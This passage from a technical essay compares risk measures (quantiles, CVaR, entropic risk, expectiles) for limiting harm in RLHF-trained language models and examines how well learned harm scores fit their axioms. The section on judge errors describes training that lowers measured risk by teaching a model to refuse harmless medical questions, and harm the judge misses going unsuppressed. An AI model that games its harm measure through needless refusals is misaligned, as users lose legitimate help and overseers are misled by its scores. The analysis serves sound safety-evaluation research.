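- Translation: $\rho(C+a)=\rho(C)+a$ for any constant $a$. Adding three points to every score adds three points to the risk, so the risk is on the same scale as the scores.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(kC)=k\,\rho(C)$ for any $k\ge 0$. If every score doubles, so does the risk.
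- Subadditivity: $\rho(C+C')\le\rho(C)+\rho(C')$. The total harm of two replies is at most as risky as the two replies assessed separately and added up.

The average and CVaR satisfy all four axioms. The quantile satisfies all but subadditivity. The frequency of harm also fails the translation axiom, since adding three points to every harm score cannot raise a probability by three. However, a limit on the frequency is equivalent to a limit on a quantile.

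Monotonicity may seem too obvious to state, yet some common measures violate it. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give an example with two robot controllers and four equally likely disturbances. One controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, because its costs are more spread out. (Their table lists this measure as failing the translation axiom too, but adding a constant does not change the variance, so it passes.)

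The pessimistic constraint in HC-RLHF also violates monotonicity, because its penalty on spread can count an even safer response as a worse one.

### Adding up the harm of two replies

Suppose a model gives two independent replies, each with a 0.6% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scoring 0. The 1% quantile of each reply is 0, because fewer than 1% of such replies score above 0. The chance that at least one of the two is harmful is

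$$1-0.994^2\approx 1.2\%,$$

so the 1% quantile of their total is 100. The quantiles of the parts add up to 0, which is less than the quantile of the whole.

For CVaR, the worst 1% of outcomes for a single reply includes the 0.6% that score 100 and another 0.4% that score 0, so the average is 60. When the scores of two replies are added, nearly all of the worst 1% of totals are 100, and a few are 200 because both replies are harmful. These totals average 100.4, which is below the subadditivity limit of 60 + 60 = 120.

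| | One reply | Two independent replies | Two replies that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1% quantile (VaR) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 1% (CVaR) | 60 | 100.4 | 120 |

When the two replies always fail together, the total is 200 in 0.6% of cases. The quantile is then back at 0, lower than for independent replies, even though the worst outcome is far more likely. In finance, this means that diversifying can raise an investor's risk as measured by a quantile.

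Subadditivity allows a developer to divide a limit among the parts of a system. If the CVaR of each of two components is at most $d/2$, the CVaR of their total is at most $d$, however their failures are related. This does not hold for quantiles. If a session consists of 100 independent replies like those above, each reply has a 1% quantile of 0, but 45% of such sessions contain at least one harmful reply. A developer who prefers chance constraints can instead divide the permitted probability $\varepsilon$, limiting each of two replies to $\varepsilon/2$. The two replies in the example would each fail a limit of 0.5%.

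Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, give a general way to construct the failure, using two events that each have a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ but a combined probability above $\varepsilon$ that at least one occurs. They also note that the problem disappears if the quantities are jointly normal and $\varepsilon$ is at most 50%. The quantile is therefore least reliable for rare failures with large consequences, whose distribution is far from normal.

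### When doubling the harm more than doubles the risk

The homogeneity axiom has its own critics. Under a coherent measure, a financial position that is acceptable without extra capital remains acceptable when an investor multiplies it by a million, and Föllmer and Weber call this questionable. A very large position may be hard to sell, for example. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, introduced a broader class, the convex risk measures, which keep monotonicity and translation but replace the other two axioms with

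$$\rho\big(kC+(1-k)C'\big)\;\le\;k\,\rho(C)+(1-k)\,\rho(C'),\qquad 0\le k\le 1.$$

Under a convex risk measure, the risk of a blend of two sources of harm is never higher than the weighted average of their risks. A convex measure that also satisfies homogeneity is coherent.

The best-known convex measure that is not coherent is the entropic risk measure,

$$\rho(C)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C}\big],$$

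where a larger $\gamma$ means more aversion to risk. With $\gamma=0.05$, a reply with a 0.6% chance of scoring 100 has a risk of about 13. If the harmful score doubles to 200, the risk rises to about 98, while CVaR merely doubles. For two independent replies the entropic risks add up exactly, to about 25 in this example. The exponential surrogate for a chance constraint is also a limit on entropic risk. With the settings in the earlier example ($b=1$, $t=5$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$), it requires an entropic risk of at most about 0.4.

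Convexity here refers to taking a weighted average of two scores. Choosing one of two policies at random is a different operation, and CVaR is not convex under it. In the earlier example, two policies each had a CVaR of 10, but a coin toss between them had a CVaR of 14.5.

### CVaR as an average under a worse mix of outputs

Every coherent risk measure, under mild technical conditions, is the highest average score over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set has a simple description. An imaginary adversary may change how often each output occurs, as long as no output becomes more than $1/\varepsilon$ times as common as before:

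$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\max_{w}\Big\{\mathbb{E}[wC]\;:\;0\le w\le \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon},\;\mathbb{E}[w]=1\Big\}.$$

The weight $w$ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies an output's probability. The adversary does best by applying the largest allowed factor, $1/\varepsilon$, to the worst outputs until their probabilities add up to 1, which leaves only the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of the original distribution. With a tail fraction of 1%, the largest factor is 100. For Model B, this raises the probability of outputs scoring 100 from 0.2% to 20%, and the average becomes 20. For Model A, a factor of 50 is enough for outputs scoring 10 to make up the whole distribution, and the average becomes 10.

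This formula also gives a short proof of subadditivity. The CVaR of the total of two scores is the sum of their averages under the weights that are worst for the total, and each of those averages is at most that score's own CVaR.

Because of this reweighting, CVaR also gives a guarantee about average harm when the prompts change. In an earlier example, a model scored +5 on risky prompts, which made up 1% of the total, and −1 on all others. Its CVaR for the worst 10% of outputs is −0.4, so its average stays below a limit of 0 under any change that makes no output more than ten times as common. Its CVaR for the worst 5% is +0.2, and the average reaches that value when risky prompts rise to 20% of the total.

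The same reasoning applies to a change in sampling temperature. A model that complied with a harmful request 0.1% of the time at $T=1$ complied 3.1% of the time at $T=2$. This 31-fold increase is within the factor of 100 that the worst-1% average covers. The worst-1% average of 10 at $T=1$ was therefore an upper bound on the ordinary average at $T=2$, which was 3.1. But if compliance starts at one in a million, it becomes about 1,000 times as common at $T=2$, and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't cover a prompt that never occurs in ordinary use, because a probability of zero multiplied by any finite factor is still zero.

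For convex measures, a penalty takes the place of the strict cap on reweighting:

$$\rho(C)=\sup_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[C]-\alpha(Q)\big\}.$$

Here $Q$ is an alternative distribution of outcomes, and the penalty $\alpha(Q)$ expresses how implausible it is. For the entropic risk measure, the penalty is the KL divergence of $Q$ from the original distribution, divided by $\gamma$. Föllmer and Weber compare the alternative distributions to stress tests, some of which count more in the risk assessment than others.

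### From coherent measures to CVaR

Many risk measures satisfy the four axioms and so are coherent, including the average, CVaR at any tail fraction and the worst possible score. Two further axioms narrow the choice considerably.

Law invariance requires two scores with the same distribution to have the same risk. A pooled measure with this property cannot distinguish harm concentrated on a few prompts from the same harm spread over all of them.

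Kusuoka showed in 2001 that CVaR is the building block for all coherent measures with this property. In Föllmer and Weber's statement of the theorem, any such measure has the form

$$\rho(C)=\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\int \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)\,\mu(d\varepsilon).$$

Each $\mu$ is a set of weights for mixing CVaRs at different tail fractions, and the measure is the highest value over a collection $\mathcal{M}$ of such mixtures.

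The other axiom is comonotone additivity. Two scores are comonotone if one never falls when the other rises. Neither can then offset the other, so the axiom requires the risk of their sum to equal the sum of their risks, as was the case for the CVaRs of the two replies that always failed together. With this axiom, the collection $\mathcal{M}$ shrinks to a single mixture, and the result is a spectral risk measure. Majumdar and Pavone trace these measures to work by Acerbi in 2002. One example is the "worse of two outputs" measure, which is a mixture of CVaRs at all tail fractions, each weighted in proportion to its tail fraction.

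A single quantile is not a coherent risk measure because it gives all the weight to one point of the distribution and none to the worse outputs beyond it. This violates the requirement that worse quantiles never get less weight.

These representations imply that if one harm distribution has a CVaR no higher than another's at every tail fraction, every law-invariant convex risk measure ranks it as no riskier. This condition, called second-order stochastic dominance, is easier to satisfy than first-order dominance, which compares the quantiles themselves. Model A's CVaR is lower than Model B's at tail fractions below 2% and equal to it at all others. So no law-invariant convex measure can rank B as safer, even though neither model dominates the other quantile by quantile. A developer who prefers B because 2,000 severe outputs in a million seem better than 20,000 moderate ones is rejecting convexity,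 not just choosing a different tail fraction.

Economists have also looked for axioms that only CVaR satisfies. Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, use four: monotonicity, law invariance, prudence and no reward for concentration. Prudence is a continuity condition. If a sequence of approximations converges to the true score, their risks must not converge to a value below the true risk. No reward for concentration means that there is some tail event such that, whenever two scores both take their worst values within it, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks.

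An example shows how the last axiom excludes other measures. Suppose one reply scores 100 in the first half of a 1% tail event, a second reply scores 100 in the other half, and both score 0 otherwise. The CVaR at 1% is 50 for each reply and 100 for their sum, so there is no discount. The CVaR at 0.5% is 100 for each reply but also 100 for their sum, a discount of half from the combined 200. A mixture of these two CVaRs would also give a discount, so only the CVaR at 1% qualifies for this tail event. The axioms do not determine how large the tail event should be, so the developer still has to choose $\varepsilon$.

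*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) points out that subadditivity follows from these four axioms and need not be assumed, which makes the result stronger than one that assumes coherence at the start. However, *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls the axiom of no reward for concentration "arguably quite strong", because it prescribes an exact sum for a whole class of cases. The paper replaces it with a general aversion to concentrated risk. On its own, this aversion leads to measures that depend on both CVaR and the average, but adding monotonicity, translation and the continuity condition again leads to CVaR alone.

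### Errors in the data

The main argument against CVaR is statistical. Suppose an evaluator samples 10,000 harmless responses, and the judge gives one of them a score of 10,000 instead of 0. The worst 1% consists of 100 responses, so the estimated CVaR rises from 0 to 100. The average rises to 1, and the 1% quantile stays at 0. In general, if a judge overrates a fraction $q$ of all outputs by $\delta$ points, and those outputs are in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$, CVaR rises by $q\delta/\varepsilon$.

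Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, describe a conflict between subadditivity and robustness. An estimate is robust in Frank Hampel's classical sense if a small change in the distribution that produces the data can change the estimate only slightly. A change counts as small even if it makes a few observations wrong by any amount. Cont and colleagues find that estimating CVaR is less robust than taking a quantile of past data. Föllmer and Weber credit Kou, Peng and Heyde (2013) with a similar observation, and add that no law-invariant convex measure is robust in Hampel's sense.

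Föllmer and Weber do not see this as a decisive objection. CVaR is meant to be sensitive to the tail, and an estimate unaffected by a single mistaken score of 10,000 would also be unaffected by a correct one. They describe later work by Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle that replaces the yes-or-no definition with degrees of robustness. Two distributions then count as close only if their tails are also close, and each convex measure gets an index of robustness from 0 to 1. CVaR gets the maximum of 1, while the entropic risk measure gets 0 because its exponential can magnify a tiny change in the tail without limit. Setting a maximum score also limits the effect of errors. If scores lie between 0 and 100, misjudging one response in 10,000 can change the CVaR of the worst 1% by at most one point.

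When the frequency of harm is close to the limit, a small judging error can change the quantile much more than CVaR. Suppose 0.95% of a model's outputs score 100 and the rest should score 0, but the judge wrongly gives 100 to another 0.1%. The 1% quantile rises from 0 to 100, while CVaR rises only from 95 to 100.

Training tends to produce this situation, because a policy that maximises reward under a chance constraint will usually use up the permitted frequency. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* shows that, in many simple problems, minimising value at risk generally gives solutions that are not robust, while minimising expected shortfall gives robust ones. The robustness argument for quantiles is therefore stronger when an evaluator measures a finished model than when a developer trains a model against the measure.

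### Scoring forecasts of the tail

A second statistical objection concerns forecasts. Suppose two teams predict the risk of a model before its release, and the developer later observes the actual harm scores. To compare the forecasts, the developer needs a scoring function that penalises the distance between a forecast and each observation and gives the correct forecast the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if such a function exists for it. The mean is elicitable, with squared error as its scoring function. Quantiles are elicitable too. For the 1% quantile, the scoring function penalises each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast 99 times as heavily as each point by which it falls short.

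CVaR has no such function. Gneiting argued in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) that elicitability is crucial for backtesting, which checks risk forecasts against later outcomes. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) summarises his proof, which relies on mixing two distributions with the same risk. If CVaR had a scoring function, a forecast of 10 would have the lowest expected penalty under each of the two policies with a CVaR of 10. The expected penalty under a coin toss between the policies is the average of the two, so 10 would have the lowest expected penalty there as well. But the CVaR of the coin toss is 14.5.

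The difficulty disappears if each team forecasts the quantile and CVaR together. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, prove that the pair is elicitable under mild conditions, even though CVaR on its own is not. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR as a minimum suggests one suitable score. For a forecast quantile $v$ and a forecast CVaR $e>0$, the penalty is

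$$S(v,e;C)=\frac{1}{e}\Big(v+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\max(C-v,0)\Big)+\ln e.$$

For any $e$, the expected penalty is lowest when $v$ is the true quantile. The average of the bracket is then the true CVaR, and the expected penalty is lowest when $e$ equals it. For Model B at 1%, the correct forecast, a quantile of 0 and a CVaR of 20, has an expected penalty of 4.00. Forecasting a CVaR of 10 raises it to 4.30, and forecasting 40 raises it to 4.19. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that this method can only compare joint forecasts. A team with a good CVaR forecast and a poor quantile forecast may rank below a team with a poor CVaR forecast and a good quantile forecast.

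Coherence and elicitability are compatible, but only for one family of measures, the expectiles. An expectile is the value $z$ that satisfies

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C-z,0)]=\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\max(z-C,0)],\qquad \alpha\ge\beta>0.$$

The expectile is a balance point $z$ at which scores above $z$, weighted by $\alpha$, count more heavily than scores below it, weighted by $\beta$. When $\alpha=\beta$, it is the mean. When $\alpha$ is 99 times $\beta$, the expectile is 6.7 for Model A and 16.6 for Model B. Expectiles lack comonotone additivity, so the combined risk of two replies that always fail together can be lower than the sum of their separate risks. They are also harder to explain to a regulator than the average of the worst 1%.

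Kou and Peng, in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014), instead give up subadditivity and propose median shortfall, the median of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes. For the worst 1%, this is the 0.5% quantile, so it is elicitable and robust, but it still does not measure how severe the outcomes beyond that point are. Model B's median shortfall at 1% is 0.

| Measure | Coherent | Comonotone additive | Elicitable alone | Robust in Hampel's sense |
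|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quantile, including median shortfall | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expectile with $\alpha>\beta$ | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Entropic risk | No, but convex | No | Yes | No |

The average is the only law-invariant risk measure that is coherent, comonotone additive and elicitable. This is an argument for limiting average harm, but the average also treats a guaranteed harm score of 0.2 and a 0.2% chance of a score of 100 as equally risky.

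The lack of elicitability matters less for a safety limit than for comparing forecasts, because a developer can check whether a finished model's CVaR is below $d$ without a scoring function, by computing a confidence bound from samples as Prompt Risk Control does. Föllmer and Weber cite Acerbi and Szekely, and also Davis, who question how much elicitability matters even for backtesting at banks. CVaR does have a closely related property that helps when minimising risk. It is the minimum of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula over $\eta$, and the quantile is the value of $\eta$ that attains this minimum. Embrechts, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes risk, elicitability, and the Expected Shortfall*, call measures of this kind Bayes risk measures and prove that, under a continuity condition, CVaR measures are the only coherent ones.

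### Risk over several turns

In a conversation, harm can build up over several turns, and an operator can reassess the risk after each one. Majumdar and Pavone call these assessments time-consistent if a plan that is certain to be judged less risky than another later is also judged less risky now. For example, if two plans are the same for the first turn, and one will be judged less risky after that turn whatever happens in it, that plan must also be judged less risky at the start.

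CVaR violates this condition. Suppose a user's first message will be about medicine or law, with equal probability, and the developer uses the average of the worst 1%. Under plan X, every medical conversation scores 20, while legal conversations score 100 in 0.2% of cases and 0 otherwise. CVaR is then 20 for either topic. Under plan Y, every conversation scores 25. Once the topic is known, X is better in both cases. Before the first message, however, X has a 0.1% chance of a score of 100 and about a 50% chance of a score of 20, which gives a CVaR of

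$$\frac{0.001\times 100+0.009\times 20}{0.01}=28.$$

The developer would choose plan Y at the start but want to switch to plan X after the first message, whichever topic came up. With a limit of 25, plan X is unacceptable at the start but acceptable after any first message.

One remedy is to nest the risk measure, so that the assessment at each turn uses the risk of everything that comes after it:

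$$\rho_1\Big(C_1+\rho_2\big(C_2+\rho_3(C_3+\cdots)\big)\Big).$$

Here $C_k$ is the harm in turn $k$, and $\rho_k$ is the risk of that harm, assessed just before the turn. In the example, the nested CVaR is 20 for plan X and 25 for plan Y at every stage. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this form for robots that make a series of decisions, and RSA applies the same idea to each token of a response.

Requiring consistency makes the resulting number difficult to interpret, as Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge, and can make it as conservative as RSA's token-by-token version. Suppose a conversation causes harm of 100 only when a 1% event happens in each of two turns. The ordinary CVaR for the worst 1% of conversations is then 1, but the nested CVaR is 100, the same as if that harm were certain.

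The average is time-consistent, since an average of averages is the overall average. The entropic risk measure is also time-consistent, without any change to its result. CVaR's inconsistency matters most for an agent that replans as it goes. A chatbot with a fixed policy cannot switch plans, but its developer still has to decide whether to apply the limit to whole conversations at the start or to every situation that can arise within them.

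### From banks to robots

Banking regulators use risk measures to decide how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Value at risk was the standard measure, even though it can penalise diversification and does not reflect the size of losses beyond the quantile. These two defects led to the axioms. Because of the second, a bank could sell a contract that brings in a steady fee and has a 0.9% chance of an enormous loss, without increasing its 1% value at risk. The 2008 financial crisis drew attention to further problems, including regulators' heavy reliance on probabilities estimated from past data.

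According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines for market risk. Wang and Zitikis likewise describe expected shortfall as the standard measure for market risk in the recent Basel accords. The change was not universal. Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures* lists both measures under the Basel rules, value at risk under the European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers, and expected shortfall under the Swiss Solvency Test. The statistical objections were part of the debate, and a regulatory consultation quoted in Wang's *Robustness of risk measures in aggregation* asked about "challenges in delivering robust backtesting" after a move to expected shortfall.

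Majumdar and Pavone argue that robotics needs a similar standard. They note that a passenger would not be reassured that a self-driving car does not crash on average, while a car that had to rule out every possible crash would never drive. To find measures between these extremes, they imagine a government agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the costs the robot might cause. The risk $\rho(C)$ is the size of this deposit.

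The deposit gives each axiom a practical meaning. A robot that always costs at least as much as another should need at least as large a deposit. Adding a fixed fee should raise the deposit by the amount of the fee, and changing the currency should change only the units. Two robots operating together should not need more than their separate deposits combined, since one may make up for the other's failure. Majumdar and Pavone add comonotone additivity and law invariance, and the risk measures that satisfy all of these axioms are exactly the spectral risk measures. They therefore advise against using value at risk or mean plus variance to assess robots.

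The average and the worst case both satisfy all six of their axioms, so the axioms do not settle the choice they begin with. They suggest learning a measure from how people assess risk in the task at hand, and they doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit every task. For example, a humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning away from the vertical and another for looking away from a target. It cannot perform these two parts of a movement separately, so the sum of their separate risks has no clear meaning.

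The argument also depends on all costs being in money, an assumption that Majumdar and Pavone list before the six axioms. An agency can add the repair bills of two robots, convert them into another currency, or hold a deposit against them.

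## Whether the axioms fit learned harm scores

Money has a natural zero and a fixed unit, and the sum of two costs is itself a cost. A learned harm score may have none of these properties. Most cost models learn from people's judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is more harmful, and these judgments leave much of the score undetermined.

### What comparisons leave open

Let $y^+$ be the response that people judged more harmful and $y^-$ the other one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, training minimises

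$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y^+)-c(x,y^-)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If every score for a prompt rises by an amount $h(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, the difference between two responses' scores stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that the predicted choices do not change. The loss does not change either. The comparisons therefore do not determine which score separates safe responses from unsafe ones, or whether a response to one prompt is worse than a response to another.

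Such offsets do the least damage to a limit on the average. For a given $\lambda$, the ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{(r-\lambda C)/\beta}$ and rescales the results within the prompt. An offset multiplies the probabilities of all responses to a prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. The offsets change only the measured average, by $\mathbb{E}[h(x)]$, and therefore the $\lambda$ needed to meet a given limit. Under a chance constraint or a limit on pooled CVaR, the penalty starts at a threshold that all prompts share, so an offset can change which responses are penalized.

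Suppose two prompts are equally common. Responses to the first score 20 before training and 10 after, and responses to the second always score 0. The average of the worst 10% falls from 20 to 10. Another cost model that fits the same comparisons might score the first prompt's responses 25 points lower, at −5 before training and −15 after. The average of the worst 10% then stays at 0. The overall average falls by 5 points under both models.

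RAD compares the trained policy's quantiles with the reference policy's, so an offset common to all prompts cancels out. Offsets that differ between prompts can still change which responses lie in the tail.

In practice the offsets are not arbitrary, because a network trained on many prompts generalises from one to another. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much information the offsets carry about helpfulness. People had rated a pool of responses to 378 prompts from 0 to 4, and six reward models scored the same responses. The 30% with the highest scores had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model, against 2.83 for the whole pool. *Poolwise* then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This kept every ranking within a prompt but removed most of the offset, and the average rating of the top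 30% fell by 0.07 to 0.33. For the three models trained on pairwise comparisons, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33, so their offsets were informative even though the training loss had not constrained them.

Comparisons across prompts were still the main weakness. Choosing the best number of responses to take from each prompt, while keeping each model's rankings within prompts, would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting those rankings as well would have added at most another 0.055. A pooled tail of harm scores also relies on comparisons across prompts, although the worst 1% of harm is a much smaller and more unusual set than the most helpful 30%.

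Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons significantly improved reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. If the comparisons link all the prompts, they fix every offset up to a single shared constant, the zero point.

### Where zero comes from

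*Safe RLHF* sets the zero point with safety labels. For each response, Dai and colleagues add the term $-\log\sigma(s\cdot c(x,y))$ to the loss, where $s=+1$ if annotators labelled the response unsafe and $s=-1$ if they labelled it safe. They interpret this term as a comparison with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, which scores 0 on every prompt. Adding an offset to a prompt's scores now changes the loss, so the labels also help to align scores across prompts.

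The labels indicate which side of zero a response's score should be on, but not how far from zero it should be. If all the responses to a prompt are unsafe, the label terms in the training loss keep shrinking as the scores rise. A chance constraint with a threshold of 0 depends only on the sign of the score, while the average and CVaR also depend on its distance from zero.

HC-RLHF's cost model has no label terms. Chittepu and colleagues say such terms artificially inflate the scores of harmful responses and deflate those of harmless ones. They still treat scores above 0 as harmful and set limits at or below 0. Their comparison with Safe RLHF uses one cost model for both methods, so adding the same constant to every score cannot change which method has the lower average, but it can change the reported 99% share of safe responses.

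The RAD paper is unclear about whether its cost model was trained with safety labels. It says that the training followed Safe RLHF's procedure for cost models, but also that it used the standard Bradley–Terry objective, and the formula in the appendix has no label terms. If the formula is right, the paper's shares of safe responses compare the models at a common threshold, but that threshold may not be the border between safe and unsafe. This matters less for RAD's own constraint, which measures improvement over a reference policy.

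### What one point of harm measures

Bradley–Terry scores have a unit, but it measures how much people agree about which output is worse. A mild insult and a polite answer can score several points apart because nearly everyone agrees that the insult is worse. Two sets of bomb-making instructions get the same score if people are evenly split over which is worse, even if following one would kill far more people.

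RAD and HC-RLHF took their comparisons from a dataset whose annotators had to rank every safe response as less harmful than every unsafe response to the same prompt (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *BeaverTails*). Because safe responses always rank as less harmful, the loss keeps falling as the gap between safe and unsafe scores widens. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how long training continues.

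The same fitted model can also be expressed on more than one scale. Bradley–Terry gives $y^+$ a probability of $e^{c^+}/(e^{c^+}+e^{c^-})$ of being the response that people choose, so a developer could record the strengths $e^c$ instead of the scores $c$. A policy that always scores 2 looks worse on average than one that scores 0 half the time and 3.5 the other half, which averages 1.75. Measured by strengths, the first policy averages 7.4 and the second 17.1, so the first looks better.

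### Changing the scale

Changing the scale of the scores doesn't affect chance constraints or first-order dominance, as long as the scores stay in the same order and thresholds are converted to the new scale. But it can change how models compare on average harm. The table shows Models A and B on the original scale, after taking the logarithm of one plus the score, and after squaring the score.

| | A, $C$ | B, $C$ | A, $\ln(1+C)$ | B, $\ln(1+C)$ | A, $C^2$ | B, $C^2$ |
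|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency above the threshold (originally 5) | 2% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% quantile (VaR) | 10 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.009 | 2 | 20 |
| Average of the worst 1% (CVaR) | 10 | 20 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 100 | 2,000 |

A is worse than B on every scale when measured by frequency or by the quantile. Their averages are equal on the original scale, but A's is five times higher after taking logarithms and B's is ten times higher after squaring. B has the worse CVaR on the original scale, and A has the worse CVaR on the logarithmic scale.

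The earlier conclusion that no law-invariant convex measure can rank B as safer therefore holds only on the original scale. On the logarithmic scale, B's CVaR is lower at every tail fraction above about 0.4%. A developer who prefers B can accept convexity and believe that an output scoring 100 is less than ten times as bad as one scoring 10. Compressing the upper end of the scale can reverse a CVaR comparison that holds at every tail fraction, but stretching the upper end, as squaring does, cannot.

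Risk theorists call the quantile's immunity ordinal covariance. In symbols, it requires

$$\rho(\varphi(C))=\varphi(\rho(C))$$

for every continuous, strictly increasing function $\varphi$ that maps the real line onto itself. Bellini and Liebrich (2026), in *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope*, treat the property as a matter of degree and work out which rescalings each measure passes through in this way. Quantiles allow all of them. The average allows only a change of zero and unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the entropic risk measure allows only a change of zero. CVaR allows a change of zero and unit, by the translation and homogeneity axioms, but the logarithm is already too much for it.

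*An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions* (Chambers, 2009) makes this property its main axiom. Quantiles are the only measures that have ordinal covariance, respect first-order dominance and satisfy a continuity condition called upper semicontinuity. *An axiomatization of $\Lambda$-quantiles* (2021) points out that ordinal covariance implies the translation axiom and positive homogeneity, so subadditivity is the only one of the four coherence axioms that a quantile can fail. The only quantile that satisfies it is the highest possible score. A developer who wants a coherent measure that does not depend on the scale can therefore use only the almost-sure constraint, which a model under plain sampling cannot meet.

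Bellini and Liebrich also study Lambda-quantiles, in which the probability level varies with the score. If the level changes only at a few scores, the measure allows every rescaling that leaves those scores unchanged. Similarly, a developer who sets several chance constraints needs a scale that is meaningful at the thresholds, but the spacing between them is irrelevant.

### Adding the harm of two replies

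Subadditivity makes sense only if it makes sense to add two scores. On a logarithmic scale, a reply with an original score of 100 scores 4.6. Adding the logarithmic scores of two such replies gives 9.2, which is the score of a single reply with an original score of 10,200.

Adding harm scores can mislead even when the scores measure real damage. If a chatbot gives one person the same dangerous instructions twice, the second reply adds little harm. If each of two replies contains half of the instructions, both may score close to 0 even though together they are severely harmful. CVaR is still subadditive in these cases, but that guarantee applies to the sum of the scores, not to the harm the replies do together. A developer would have to score the whole conversation to measure that harm. Dai and colleagues list their restriction to single-turn conversations as a limitation.

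Subadditivity is still reasonable to require when harms fall on different people and add up, such as money lost to fraud or the number of people injured. It is also reasonable for the number of harmful replies, which has a natural zero and unit whatever scale the scorer uses. An operator could limit the average number of harmful replies on the worst 1% of days and divide that limit among several chatbots. This would protect against failures that happen together, but it would still ignore how severe each one is.

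### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a judge gives a score of 100 to all of Model B's severe outputs and to 1% of its harmless ones. It then flags about 1.2% of all outputs, and five out of six of those flags are mistakes. Every output in the worst 1% scores 100, so the measured CVaR is 100 when the true value is 20. If training removed all the real harm, the judge would still flag 1% of outputs, so the measured CVaR would stay at 100, while the measured average would fall from 1.2 to 1. Training can lower the measured CVaR only by making the wrongly flagged outputs rarer, for instance by teaching the model to refuse harmless medical questions.

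Error rates of this size are realistic, since even the best of the *Safe RLHF* cost models misclassified 4% of test responses. Crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the final policy's responses harmful. If the third-round cost model's error rate of 14% applied equally to safe and unsafe responses, about 87% of the responses it scored above zero would be safe. Many of these safe responses probably scored just above zero, so they may make up a smaller share of the extreme tail.

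Scoring errors that cancel out in the overall average still distort the average of the tail. Suppose true harm scores follow a standard normal distribution and the judge adds independent noise with the same distribution. The worst 1% of outputs have a true average of 2.7, but the judge's highest 1% of scores average 3.8, because outputs whose scores were raised by noise are overrepresented there. The outputs that received those scores have a true average of only 1.9.

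Severe outputs that the judge scores as harmless never enter the tail, so training does not suppress them. Suppose the judge misses one in ten of Model B's severe outputs, and training makes the ones the judge detects 1,000 times rarer. Measured harm falls by a factor of 1,000, but real harm falls by a factor of only about ten, and 99% of the remaining severe outputs are ones the judge misses. All three constraints share this weakness, and a larger sample scored by the same judge would not reveal it.

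Such errors change the order of the outputs, so the quantile's immunity to rescaling does not help with them. The *Safe RLHF* cost models disagreed with annotators about which response was more harmful on about a quarter of test pairs. Chen and colleagues note that automatic scores fail to preserve the human ranking, and give this as a reason to control the tail of human ratings instead. They also treat a single human rating as random, and suggest averaging over several annotators.

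### Anchoring severity

A defender of the average or CVaR can reply that comparisons are not the only source of a harm score. People can grade each response on a fixed scale, and a model can learn to predict the grades. Let $e_j$ be the score minus the grade for the $j$th of $n$ responses to a prompt, and $\bar e$ the mean of these errors. The squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+\bar e^{\,2}.$$

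The first part concerns differences within the prompt. The second penalises a gap between the prompt's average score and its average grade, which sets the offset that comparisons do not determine.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained networks with and without the second part, again on ratings of helpfulness. In networks with 1.7 billion parameters, including the second part raised the average rating of the selected 30% by 0.12 points, and the rating rose for all five seeds. Accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.3%. Developers usually choose between cost models by their accuracy on such pairs, so they could pick the model that is worse at finding a pooled tail.

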